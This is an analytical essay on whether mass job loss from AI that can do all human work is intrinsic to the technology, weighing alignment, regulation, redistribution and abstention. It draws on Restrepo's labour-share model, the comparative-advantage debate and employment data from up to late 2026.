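# Are some harms of advanced AI intrinsic to the technology? Alignment, law, redistribution and the case for not building it

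## What it means for a harm to be intrinsic to a technology

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most or all economically valuable work, whether or not it does that work better than people. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build it. They usually call their goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can in principle do all the work people do. Superintelligence would greatly exceed human ability in virtually all domains.

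People who worry about the effects of advanced AI mostly look to three remedies. Alignment is the technical effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Regulation limits what companies may build and how anyone may use it. Social policy shares out the gains, for example by taxing AI profits to pay everyone a regular income. Some writers think certain harms would occur even if all three worked, and their main example is the loss of paid work. If they are right, the remaining remedy is abstention, which means deciding not to build such systems at all rather than pausing until they are safer.

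Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that many of the dangers of AGI remain even if someone solves alignment. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he thinks this combination would let companies replace people wholesale. Developers already build safeguards into their products, so that a chatbot refuses to help with a bomb. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre grants that this may hinder some bad actors. But he thinks it will do nothing about labour disruption or the concentration of power, which are "just results of using the systems in permitted ways that profit their providers".

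Suppose an insurer gives its claims work to AI agents. The agents settle claims correctly, customers are content, and nobody breaks a rule or tricks the software, but the claims staff still lose their jobs. A better safeguard would not have prevented this, because there was no misuse to stop.

Aguirre doubts that regulation reaches much further. He asks rhetorically whether it would stop companies from replacing workers wholesale or forbid people to let AI run their companies. But a legislature could enact some of these restrictions.

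He also offers three questions for judging a risk. Would very capable, autonomous and general AI allow the harm in a way, or on a scale, that would otherwise be impossible? Does anyone stand to benefit from the things that cause it? Do systems and institutions exist that would effectively prevent it? If the answers are yes, yes and no, he sees a big problem. Mass unemployment plausibly fits that pattern. But the last question is about existing institutions, and a country can build new ones. So the test is useful for identifying harms that are likely and unguarded against, but it doesn't settle whether they are intrinsic.

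### Four senses of "intrinsic"

A writer who calls a harm intrinsic to AI may mean any of four things, and they point to different remedies.

The harm may follow from the definition of the ability. If a system can do all the work people do, then no worker has a skill that an employer could get only from a person. No law or tax could change that, because a system that left workers with such a skill would not be AGI. But the definition implies only that workers are replaceable, and a replaceable worker may keep the job for years. Aguirre moves quickly over this gap. He writes in a footnote that it would "by definition" be possible, and likely cost-saving, to swap a digital system for people who work behind a computer, have little in-person contact outside their organisation and carry no legal responsibility to outsiders. The definition does make the swap possible, but the claim that it would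 save money is a forecast about prices.

More often the claim concerns a strong causal tendency. Employers who can get the same work for less usually take it, and those who hold back may lose business to those who don't. Such a tendency has exceptions and comes in degrees. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) describes a scale for these degrees that Jenny Davis proposed in 2020. An artefact may demand or refuse a course of action, or it may only request, encourage, discourage or allow it. On that scale, AGI would encourage an employer to dismiss staff, perhaps very strongly, but would not demand it. A law or a union contract can sometimes outweigh such encouragement.

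A harm may also be close to certain under present institutions but avoidable under others. Most working adults live on wages, so losing the job means losing the income. If everyone owned a good-sized share of the machines, people who were dismissed would lose much less income, though they might still lose other things. Part of Aguirre's conclusion also depends on present conditions. He thinks AGI might go well if people build it carefully and under control, many stakeholders agree on how to govern it, and someone prevents it from developing into superintelligence, but he objects that this scenario is not open "under present circumstances".

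In other cases, the harm may come only from speed. If an economy loses a third of its jobs over sixty years, people can retire, their children can train for other work, and governments can rewrite the tax code. Six years is too short for that. Aguirre says that AGI would disrupt labour far too quickly for society to adjust, and that humanity could potentially adapt to this and several other problems, "but only with much more time". This is a large concession, because it means that part of his claim concerns harms that come from speed, which a long enough delay would prevent as well as never building AGI would.

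The differences matter because not building the technology is the most drastic response. It is the only response to a harm that follows from the technology by definition. A harm that comes from a tendency might be offset, and one that comes from institutions might be reduced by reforming them. Aguirre's stronger claims, such as that superintelligence is uncontrollable by nature, concern a different harm from unemployment and need separate support.

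### Which arrangements count as feasible

An intrinsic harm can therefore be defined as one that occurs under every feasible arrangement in which the technology provides the ability its developers intended. "Arrangement" here means the laws, pattern of ownership, pace of change and customs under which people use the technology.

A harm is intrinsic if it occurs under every feasible arrangement in which the technology works as intended. Which harms are intrinsic therefore depends largely on which arrangements count as feasible. Counting more arrangements as feasible can remove harms from the list but cannot add any.

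A harm is intrinsic to a technology if it occurs in every one of a set of possible worlds, but this definition is useful only if the set is neither too wide nor too narrow. A set containing everything that can be described without contradiction includes a world where every employer keeps every worker on out of kindness. Nobody loses a job there, so job loss is not intrinsic to AI, and by the same reasoning hardly any harm is intrinsic to anything. If the set contains only the arrangements in force today, every harm that will in fact happen counts as intrinsic, including those that a small change in the tax code would fix.

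A sensible F lies somewhere between, and placing it means judging whether any state has run something like the proposed arrangement, whether it would survive competition from countries that chose otherwise, and whether the people living under it would continue to accept its burdens. Reasonable people will answer differently, partly because they hold different views of history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that debates over whether AGI will transform society are better understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change than as disagreements about the machines. That seems right for this dispute too, since two people can agree on what AGI would be able to do and still disagree about whether a parliament could keep employers from using it.

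The other half of the definition, that the technology delivers its ability, also needs care. A law that reserves the jobs of judge and nurse for humans is a remedy, since AI can still do everything else. A law that reserves every existing job for humans would also prevent mass unemployment, but only by stopping AI from doing the work its developers built it for, which amounts to giving up AGI after paying for it. There is no sharp line between regulating the technology and abstaining from it.

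### Technologies that require a social order

Philosophers of technology have argued for decades over whether machines can determine social outcomes regardless of what their owners want. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) distinguishes two versions of the idea that they can. In the stronger version, some technologies require particular relations of power. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which he argues is so lethal that, as long as it exists, it must be controlled by a centralised and rigid chain of command, whether the state that owns it is a democracy or a dictatorship. In the weaker version, a technology is only strongly compatible with certain relations of power. Advocates of solar energy told him that scattered, small-scale panels suited a democratic society, but they did not claim that panels required one.

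Winner used "required" to mean practical rather than logical necessity, in the way that a car requires wheels. He conceded that in a world of human-made systems nothing is required "in an absolute sense". His model was an 1872 essay by Friedrich Engels, which asked anarchists to imagine that the revolution had already happened and the workers owned the cotton mills. Engels argued that the steam engine would still determine the working hours and somebody would still have to give orders, so authority in the mills would remain even without capitalists.

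Winner thought that for technologies that impose their own order, the initial choice of whether to adopt them at all was decisive. He thought neither a different design nor a change from capitalism to socialism would make a significant difference. The argument for abstaining from advanced AI has the same structure.

It is less clear whether unemployment can be intrinsic to a technology in Winner's sense. He was writing about power and authority, and he set aside the question of how many jobs a technology creates. He discussed one case of heavy job loss, the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated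 an estimated 32,000 jobs. Yet Winner classed the harvester as a flexible technology, meaning that a similar device would have had different effects if people had built or placed it differently.

That classification looks right for the growers but doubtful for the pickers. A cheaper machine might have kept small farms alive, but it is harder to see how any machine that picks tomatoes could have kept 32,000 people picking them. How the loss affected those people depended on whether they could find other work. The comparison with AGI fails here, because AGI could do the other work too. Estimating how far wages and employment would fall requires economic models.

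Winner observed that in societies that depend on large technical systems, claims of practical necessity tend to crowd out every other moral reason. Someone who proposes that workers should share in decisions, for example, is told that this is no way to run a railroad. His warning applies to both sides of the debate about AI, to the claim that employers will have to replace people as well as the claim that nobody can stop the technology.

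### Whether technology is neutral

The opposing view is that technology is neutral and only its uses are good or bad. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* illustrates this with a knife, which can be used to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. Most philosophers of technology reject neutrality, but Joseph Pitt has defended it with a good challenge. Winner had claimed that the planner Robert Moses built low overpasses on Long Island to keep buses, and the poor and black passengers who relied on them, from reaching the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt imagined a blueprint of such an overpass, in which he could find only numbers and distances, and asked his opponents to point to the value in it.

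Miller replies that an artefact embodies the value in a value-laden function if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well and those features have no other reasonable justification. The bars that divide a city bench so that nobody can sleep on it would be an example. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, thinks Pitt made a mistake earlier in the argument by describing artefacts as though they were mere physical objects. Heyndels argues that people make artefacts to do something, so any proper description of an artefact includes its function, which historians and social scientists can find out.

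On this account, developers' goals for AGI matter. The founders of one company, Mechanize, say they want AI to automate all jobs. If a system is built for that purpose, replacing workers is its intended function and could hardly count as a misuse or a side effect.

Aguirre's point about permitted uses does not depend on the neutrality debate. It requires only a reliable forecast of what people will do with a cheap substitute for labour, and someone who believes that all tools are neutral can accept that forecast. The debate does matter for the decision to build. Miller argues that rejecting neutrality places moral constraints on development, so engineers cannot leave all the responsibility with users.

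Heyndels also reads the neutrality thesis as a claim of necessity, that artefacts cannot embody values, so a single possible counterexample is enough to refute it. The same logic applies to the claim that a harm is intrinsic to AI, which means that the harm occurs under every feasible arrangement. A critic can refute that claim with one feasible arrangement that avoids the harm, so its defenders have the heavy burden of ruling out all such arrangements.

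### Blaming the economic system

Others accept that advanced AI would put people out of work but blame the economic system rather than the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, told the Financial Times in September 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) quote him in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* to support their view that the real danger may be capitalism. They argue that an economy that pursues endless growth will produce AI that serves growth at the expense of human wellbeing, however well engineers solve the technical problem. They propose that governments guarantee jobs, shorten working hours, tax wealth and turn the leading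 AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies.

Engels's method gives a way to test whether a harm is intrinsic to a technology. Suppose the revolution has happened and the public owns the data centres. The gains no longer go to a few shareholders, which is a great difference. But a public hospital that could have a machine read its X-rays for a tenth of the cost would still have a reason to do so, since it could spend the savings on patients. So the radiologist might not be needed even under public ownership.

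The diagnosis still has some force. A public owner has no shareholders to satisfy and perhaps no cheaper rival to fear, so it could still keep the radiologist on. Asked whether technology companies' vast investments could pay off without destroying jobs, Hinton replied, "I believe that it can't" (Fortune, 2025). His answer concerns investors who need a return. A state that built AI for other reasons would feel less of that pressure, though it might feel similar pressure from competing states.

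Neither Hinton nor O'Neill and colleagues attribute all of the harm to capitalism. Ma (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment* that Hinton, in the Financial Times interview, dismissed a universal basic income because it "won't deal with human dignity". He therefore expects a loss that sharing the money would not repair. O'Neill and colleagues advise people to base their identity on something other than paid work, and call this crucial if production no longer needs human labour. They also want developers to favour specialised tools over autonomous agents, which would limit what developers build.

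### The argument in five steps

The case for abstention comes out most clearly as a chain:

1. AI that is able to do all the work people do will replace them in paid work.
2. An aligned system will do this too, because replacing workers is what its owners and users want from it.
3. Law cannot prevent the replacement at an acceptable cost.
4. Transfers of money cannot make good what people lose.
5. Not building such AI is feasible, and it costs less than the harm it avoids.

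The conclusion depends on all five steps, so confidence in one of them does not justify equal confidence in the whole argument. Someone who thinks each step is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think there is about a one-in-three chance that all five hold (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A one-in-three chance of a permanent loss could still justify a good deal of caution.

The argument's first step moves from "able" to "will", and Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) dispute that move in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They reject the idea that massive layoffs follow once AI capabilities reach some threshold. They describe much knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI compresses the execution, while deciding and delivering resist automation in a way that better capabilities alone will not overcome. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal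 Technology* rejects technological determinism more generally. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that AGI is, by definition, able to decide and deliver too. But this does not fully answer the objection, because something other than ability may keep people doing that work. Legal responsibility may be one such factor, and Aguirre's own footnote exempts the jobs that carry it.

The second step depends on a narrow meaning of alignment. O'Neill and colleagues describe the alignment problem as ensuring that AI fits human intentions and values and produces no unintended or harmful outcomes. By that standard, a system that caused ruinous unemployment would be misaligned whatever its owners had wanted, and the second step would be false by definition. If alignment means only that a system pursues the goals of its developers or users, the step is a substantive and fairly plausible claim.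 The insurer's agents were aligned in this sense because they did what they were told.

The claim that the harm is intrinsic rests on the third and fourth steps, that no feasible law and no feasible transfer removes it. Whether these steps hold can depend on which of the four senses of "intrinsic" is meant. For example, if the harm comes mainly from the speed of adoption, a law that slowed adoption might be enough to remove it, and the third step would fail.

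On the fifth, the most direct opponents are Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, in *The future of AI is already written*. They accept that AI will take over virtually all jobs, and they welcome it because they expect abundance and medical cures worth far more than the jobs. They also deny that anyone can prevent it. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were ready substitutes, and that a single generation of restraint on human cloning proves little because cloning offers no competitive advantage for decades. They give more weight to nuclear weapons, which had no substitute and which many states built despite international efforts to stop them. Jan Kulveit, who writes on AI risk, answers that this leaves out human agency, including the possibility that humanity becomes better at coordinating than it has been. Drago (2025), in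 *Technocalvinism*, likewise maintains that societies can speed up some technologies relative to others.

Defenders of abstention also face a difficulty. To establish the third step, they tend to argue that competition would defeat any law protecting jobs, because firms and countries that used AI freely would outdo those that did not. The same competition could undermine a worldwide agreement not to build AI at all. Anyone who thinks the agreement is feasible but the law is not has to explain the difference. Aguirre offers a partial explanation, which is that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce a limit through them. Hiring decisions, by contrast, happen in millions of firms.

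## How AI that can do all human work would change wages and employment

The case for abstention begins with the claim that AGI will replace people in paid work. If it does, people might be unemployed, looking for jobs and not finding them, or they might have jobs that pay too little to live on. They might also keep both their jobs and their pay while the labour share, the fraction of national income that people earn by working, shrinks because other incomes grow faster.

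A falling labour share, falling wages and unemployment can each happen without the others. If output grows a hundredfold and total wages stay the same, the labour share falls to a hundredth of its old level, but no worker has to be poorer. Cheap machines may lower wages, or cause unemployment instead if a high minimum wage stops wages from falling. The economic model that deals most directly with AGI predicts only a collapse in the labour share, not the mass unemployment that most people fear.

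### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is about what happens to wages and growth in the long run if AGI exists and the supply of compute (the computing resources AI systems run on) keeps growing. Restrepo is a Yale economist who studies automation and sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

He treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work, each of which people or compute can do. The amount done of any one kind is

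X = L + Q/α

where L is the labour people put into it, Q is the compute that AI systems use on it, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of labour. For work that no machine can do, α is infinite. AGI, on Restrepo's definition, makes α finite for all work. It may still be enormous, and then automating the work would be possible but not worth the cost.

The model assumes that compute grows without limit and that doubling every input doubles output. It also assumes enough competition that each worker and each unit of compute earns what it adds to output.

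Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must keep growing for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and housing people, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount and a moderate price while everything else expands. He suggests hospitality, design, literature, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples.

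The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose AI does everything except deliver goods. Automated factories produce more every year, but the number of human drivers hardly changes, so goods pile up in warehouses and each additional delivery becomes more valuable. The compute that could make a delivery has a finite cost. Once the price of a delivery exceeds that cost, as it eventually must, automating deliveries becomes profitable. The same reasoning applies to any other bottleneck, but not to supplementary work, because the price of that work never rises high enough.

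A small invented economy helps show how this affects wages. It has 100 workers and needs two kinds of work, design and delivery. Output is the square root of the product of the two amounts, so neither is much use without the other. One unit of compute can do as much design as one worker, but matching one worker at delivery takes four units. The first row of the table has no compute, and the other two rows each have 10,000 units.

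| Stage | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| AI designs, people deliver | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| AI can do both | 2,600 | 1 | 4% |

In the middle row, production requires both people and compute, so more compute makes every worker more valuable, and quadrupling it would double the wage. In the bottom row, AI can also make deliveries, so a worker who makes one only frees the four units of compute that would otherwise have made it. Those four units would add 1 to output elsewhere, so the wage is 1, and extra compute no longer raises it.

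Restrepo proves that something similar happens however the different kinds of work combine, provided that doubling all of them doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck, output settles at

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace the whole workforce, and A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. In the bottom row of the table, A is 0.25, Q is 10,000 and H is 400. Before AGI, labour and compute multiply each other. Afterwards they simply add up, and the workforce is in effect an extra stock of compute.

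A worker in bottleneck work then earns the value of the compute needed to replace that worker. People who still do supplementary work earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them. Restrepo explains that so many people are available for this work that their pay is too low to justify spending compute on replacing them.

### How far the labour share could fall

This limit on wages stays fixed as the supply of compute grows, so the labour share is at most H / (Q + H), which tends to zero.

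Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. At the lowest brain estimate, 8 billion people perform 8 × 10²⁵. These figures give a rough ceiling on the labour share. If AGI ran on today's computers, the ceiling would be very nearly 100 per cent, because the machines could add almost nothing to what people do. It would be 50 per cent if computers performed 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second, and about 1 per cent if they performed 8 × 10²⁷.

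Reaching the 50 per cent mark would take an 80,000-fold increase in compute. By the estimates Restrepo uses, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that pace, the ceiling would fall to 50 per cent in about 44 years and to 1 per cent about 18 years later.

The calculation assumes that replacing a worker takes as many operations as a human brain performs, which is a large simplification. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any accountant with a tiny fraction of a brain's operations, whereas a robot plumber might need far more than a plumber's brain does. If AI could replace people with a hundredth of the compute, the ceiling would reach 50 per cent at 8 × 10²³ instead. These uncertainties affect when the ceiling falls much more than whether it falls, because it falls towards zero as long as compute keeps growing and the compute needed to replace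 a person does not.

The formula also applies only after AI has taken over all the bottleneck work. Even then it gives only an upper limit, because the basic model leaves out the owners of land, buildings and machinery. They receive part of national income, which is why the labour share is well below 100 per cent today.

### Whether workers would be richer or poorer

Wages stay positive in the model even when labour's share of income is near zero, because compute is always scarce and human work saves some of it. Restrepo also proves that average wages are at least as high after AGI as before it. A representative group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what it used to. If the group produced more there than it adds to the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximise total output, so the AGI economy must pay these workers at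 least their old wages.

The model doesn't predict unemployment either, because it assumes that wages adjust until everyone who offers to work has work. This assumption is unrealistic. Real countries have minimum wages, finding a job takes time, and some people would rather stop working than accept a fifth of their old pay. Still, anyone who predicts mass unemployment from AGI has to include factors like these, because the machines' ability isn't enough to cause it.

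How reassuring the result about wages is depends on the starting point. Restrepo starts from an economy without any compute, like the top row of the table. Workers in the bottom row earn twice as much as those in the top row, but four-fifths less than those in the middle row, where AI does half of the work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this problem in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain if the economy went from today's partial automation to full automation. They also cite earlier work by David Autor and Thompson, who found that wages tend to fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job.

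Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such losses. If a shortage of compute limits automation, wages change gradually and their total rises. If the pace of progress in algorithms limits it instead, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it. Pay may then drop suddenly, and it always drops when AI learns the last task that a group of workers can do. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do may meanwhile earn large premiums. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares this to the US building trades. Construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other projects.

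The proof also may not hold if land or energy is scarce, because the zone without AI would have to compete with data centres for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". However, many people own their labour but no land, so gains to landowners would not help a tenant whose wages had fallen.

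In a more hopeful case, AI also does scientific research, and its discoveries make every unit of labour and compute more productive. Restrepo's equation for this case implies that wages rise with the level of technology. Output rises even faster because compute is also growing, so the labour share still goes to zero. Workers could become much richer than they are now while earning a negligible share of total output. Whether they could keep their political influence in that position is a separate problem.

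### Comparative advantage

Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He relies on the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that producers do best when each does the work for which it gives up the least. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from making deals.

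In Smith's main example, an AI using a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor can produce only $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it for the patient would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor sees the patient instead.

This works while AI is scarce. As compute grows, AI completes the most valuable engineering projects and moves on to less valuable ones. Once the next project is worth under $1,000, it makes sense to use some of the AI to see patients. The human doctor can still find work, but the AI provides five times as much care, so the doctor can charge only a fifth of what the AI's compute costs. If that cost falls to $500, the doctor earns $100.

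Restrepo gives a similar answer in general terms. David Ricardo's example of comparative advantage has two countries and two goods. It predicts that at least one country will specialise, but not necessarily both. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price. An AGI economy with abundant compute is like the large country.

Smith thinks the objection that compute will become very cheap misses the point. He argues that a richer society will want more from AI however much of it there is, so the value of its best use will keep rising, and so will the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. He is right that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. But in Restrepo's basic model, the price of compute settles at a fixed level, because doubling all work only doubles output. Something else, such as scientific progress, would have to keep driving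 the price up. Even then, comparative advantage ensures only that people have something to offer, and their pay might still be less than they need to live on. Steve Newman argues more broadly in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the principle depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of strong AI.

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. Smith discusses this case himself, noting that horses needed urban land for stables and people to look after them, and that both became more profitable in other uses. He concludes that comparative advantage protects workers only if AI faces a limit that people do not. Compute is such a limit, but energy is not, since people need it too. If the owners of AI could easily turn more energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until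 other people could not afford fuel or food.

Smith thinks most governments would step in before that happened. He also thinks the rising cost of chip factories may limit AI first. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible, and he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

A limit on compute is relevant to whether the harm is intrinsic, since in Restrepo's model the labour share tends to zero only because compute grows without end. If governments fixed total compute at 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second, AGI could still do any kind of work, but the ceiling on the labour share would stay at 50 per cent.

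### New tasks and work that needs a person

Automation has been destroying jobs for two centuries without making people unemployable, largely because new kinds of work appeared. Smith points out that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950. The median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models this history. In the model, machines take over old tasks while firms invent new ones that people, at first, do better. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to capital, which gives firms a reason to invent tasks that use labour. Under some conditions, automation and the creation of new tasks balance, and labour's share of income holds steady.

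Some new jobs of this kind already exist. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer 2026 YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers. About 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for it, and about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI. The survey relies on people knowing why they lost a job, and it misses jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

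The new-tasks argument depends on people having a head start on new work, and they would have none if AI could learn a new job as quickly as a person. If AI took thirty years to catch up with each new task, people could spend whole careers on new work, but a lag of a few weeks would support hardly any employment. In Restrepo's later model, the head start cannot last, because the model assumes a fixed list of all valuable work and AI that eventually learns every item. In the earlier model, people have to redesign machines for each task, which by definition they would not have to do with AGI. The historical record is therefore weaker evidence about AGI than it first appears.

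Some work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to see struggle and achieve. Restrepo anticipates this sort of objection by imagining an AI that emulates the world's best therapists, is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly. He doubts that many people would insist on a human instead, and he thinks enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. That seems plausible for medicine but not for sport, where a faster machine can't replace a human sprinter.

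Even a modest preference for human work could change this result. If people always spent a tenth of their income on things that only a person can provide, the labour share would never fall below a tenth, and total pay for this work would grow as fast as the economy. If output grew a hundredfold from a starting point where the labour share was 60 per cent, that pay would be more than sixteen times all previous wages, although a few stars might earn most of it. Restrepo's definition of AGI rules this case out, because human work would then be a bottleneck that no amount of compute could relieve. Thompson and colleagues add that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they grow richer, which Restrepo's assumption about constant returns also excludes. The prediction about the labour share therefore depends partly on a guess about what very rich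 consumers will want.

Checking what AI does may also remain human work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of getting AI to do a task falls quickly, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Pay would go to people who can judge the results and accept liability for them. But they expect the supply of such people to shrink, because junior staff learn judgement by doing the routine work that AI would take over. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They don't think AI can safely do the checking, because it would share the blind spots of the systems it checked. If engineers solved that problem, verification could be automated too.

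Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will grow as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. They cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models from 2014 to 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Such progress reduces the compute needed to replace a worker, so wages could come under pressure even if chips stopped improving. Slow growth in compute would mainly delay the effect on wages, which helps if the harm comes from the speed of the change.

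### Employment up to late 2026

Generative AI came into wide use after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and economists have since looked for its effects on employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. They followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

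They found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in data to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

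Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell because firms hired fewer of them. Those who already had jobs left or lost them less often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work with it. We would expect this pattern if AI were causing the decline.

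But other causes are possible, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators that do not establish cause. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment grew by about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts this gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Something else may have been hurting graduates, but AI could also be affecting them in particular, because it is good at the sort of knowledge that people get from textbooks.

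The more and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

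By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable change in workers' earnings or hours in earlier data from Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers did report that chatbots saved them around 3 per cent of their time. These results come from the first two years of chatbots, before AI agents that carry out long tasks had spread.

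The findings of more recent American studies also conflict. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

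This is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who cannot get a first job as a programmer may take another kind of job. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, conflicts more sharply with the payroll study. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment, but real wage growth that was 6.7 per cent lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted and base pay did not. The two studies use different data and cover different periods, and it is too early to say which result will hold up.

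Official figures for November 2026 show no surge in American unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the rate at 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Among people over 25 with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent. But unemployment fell because the labour force shrank by about a million. The number of people in work also fell slightly over the year, from 163.8 to 163.6 million. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

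AI need not be the cause of any of this. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that when net immigration is close to zero, an economy can add few jobs without unemployment rising (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). Average hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent over the year, less than the 3.7 per cent inflation rate reported in Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). An hour's pay therefore bought slightly less while unemployment was also falling, which is one more reason to consider wages and employment separately. Rainey also credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing employment to grow.

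### Evidence from AI that cannot yet do everything

All these data come from a period when AI could do only some work, as in the middle row of the table. In that row, AI does all the design, and wages are ten times what they were without it. Wages fall only when AI can also deliver. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore what we would expect from Restrepo's model, and it offers little reassurance about AGI. The 19 per cent gap among young workers does not confirm the prediction about AGI either, because earlier machines also closed some occupations to newcomers, who found work elsewhere.

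The data are more informative about how quickly employers act on what AI can do. So far most seem to have hired less rather than dismissed staff, and after more than three years the effect is visible in one age group. This gives some support to the view that mass layoffs do not follow automatically once AI reaches a certain level of ability. However, firms were adopting tools that still needed people to work with them, and they might move faster with a system that did not.

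Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts gave inequality and unemployment from AI a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a financial loss of $100 billion, a small fraction of one per cent of the world's yearly output, counted as catastrophic, so the survey provides little evidence about a permanent loss of paid work.

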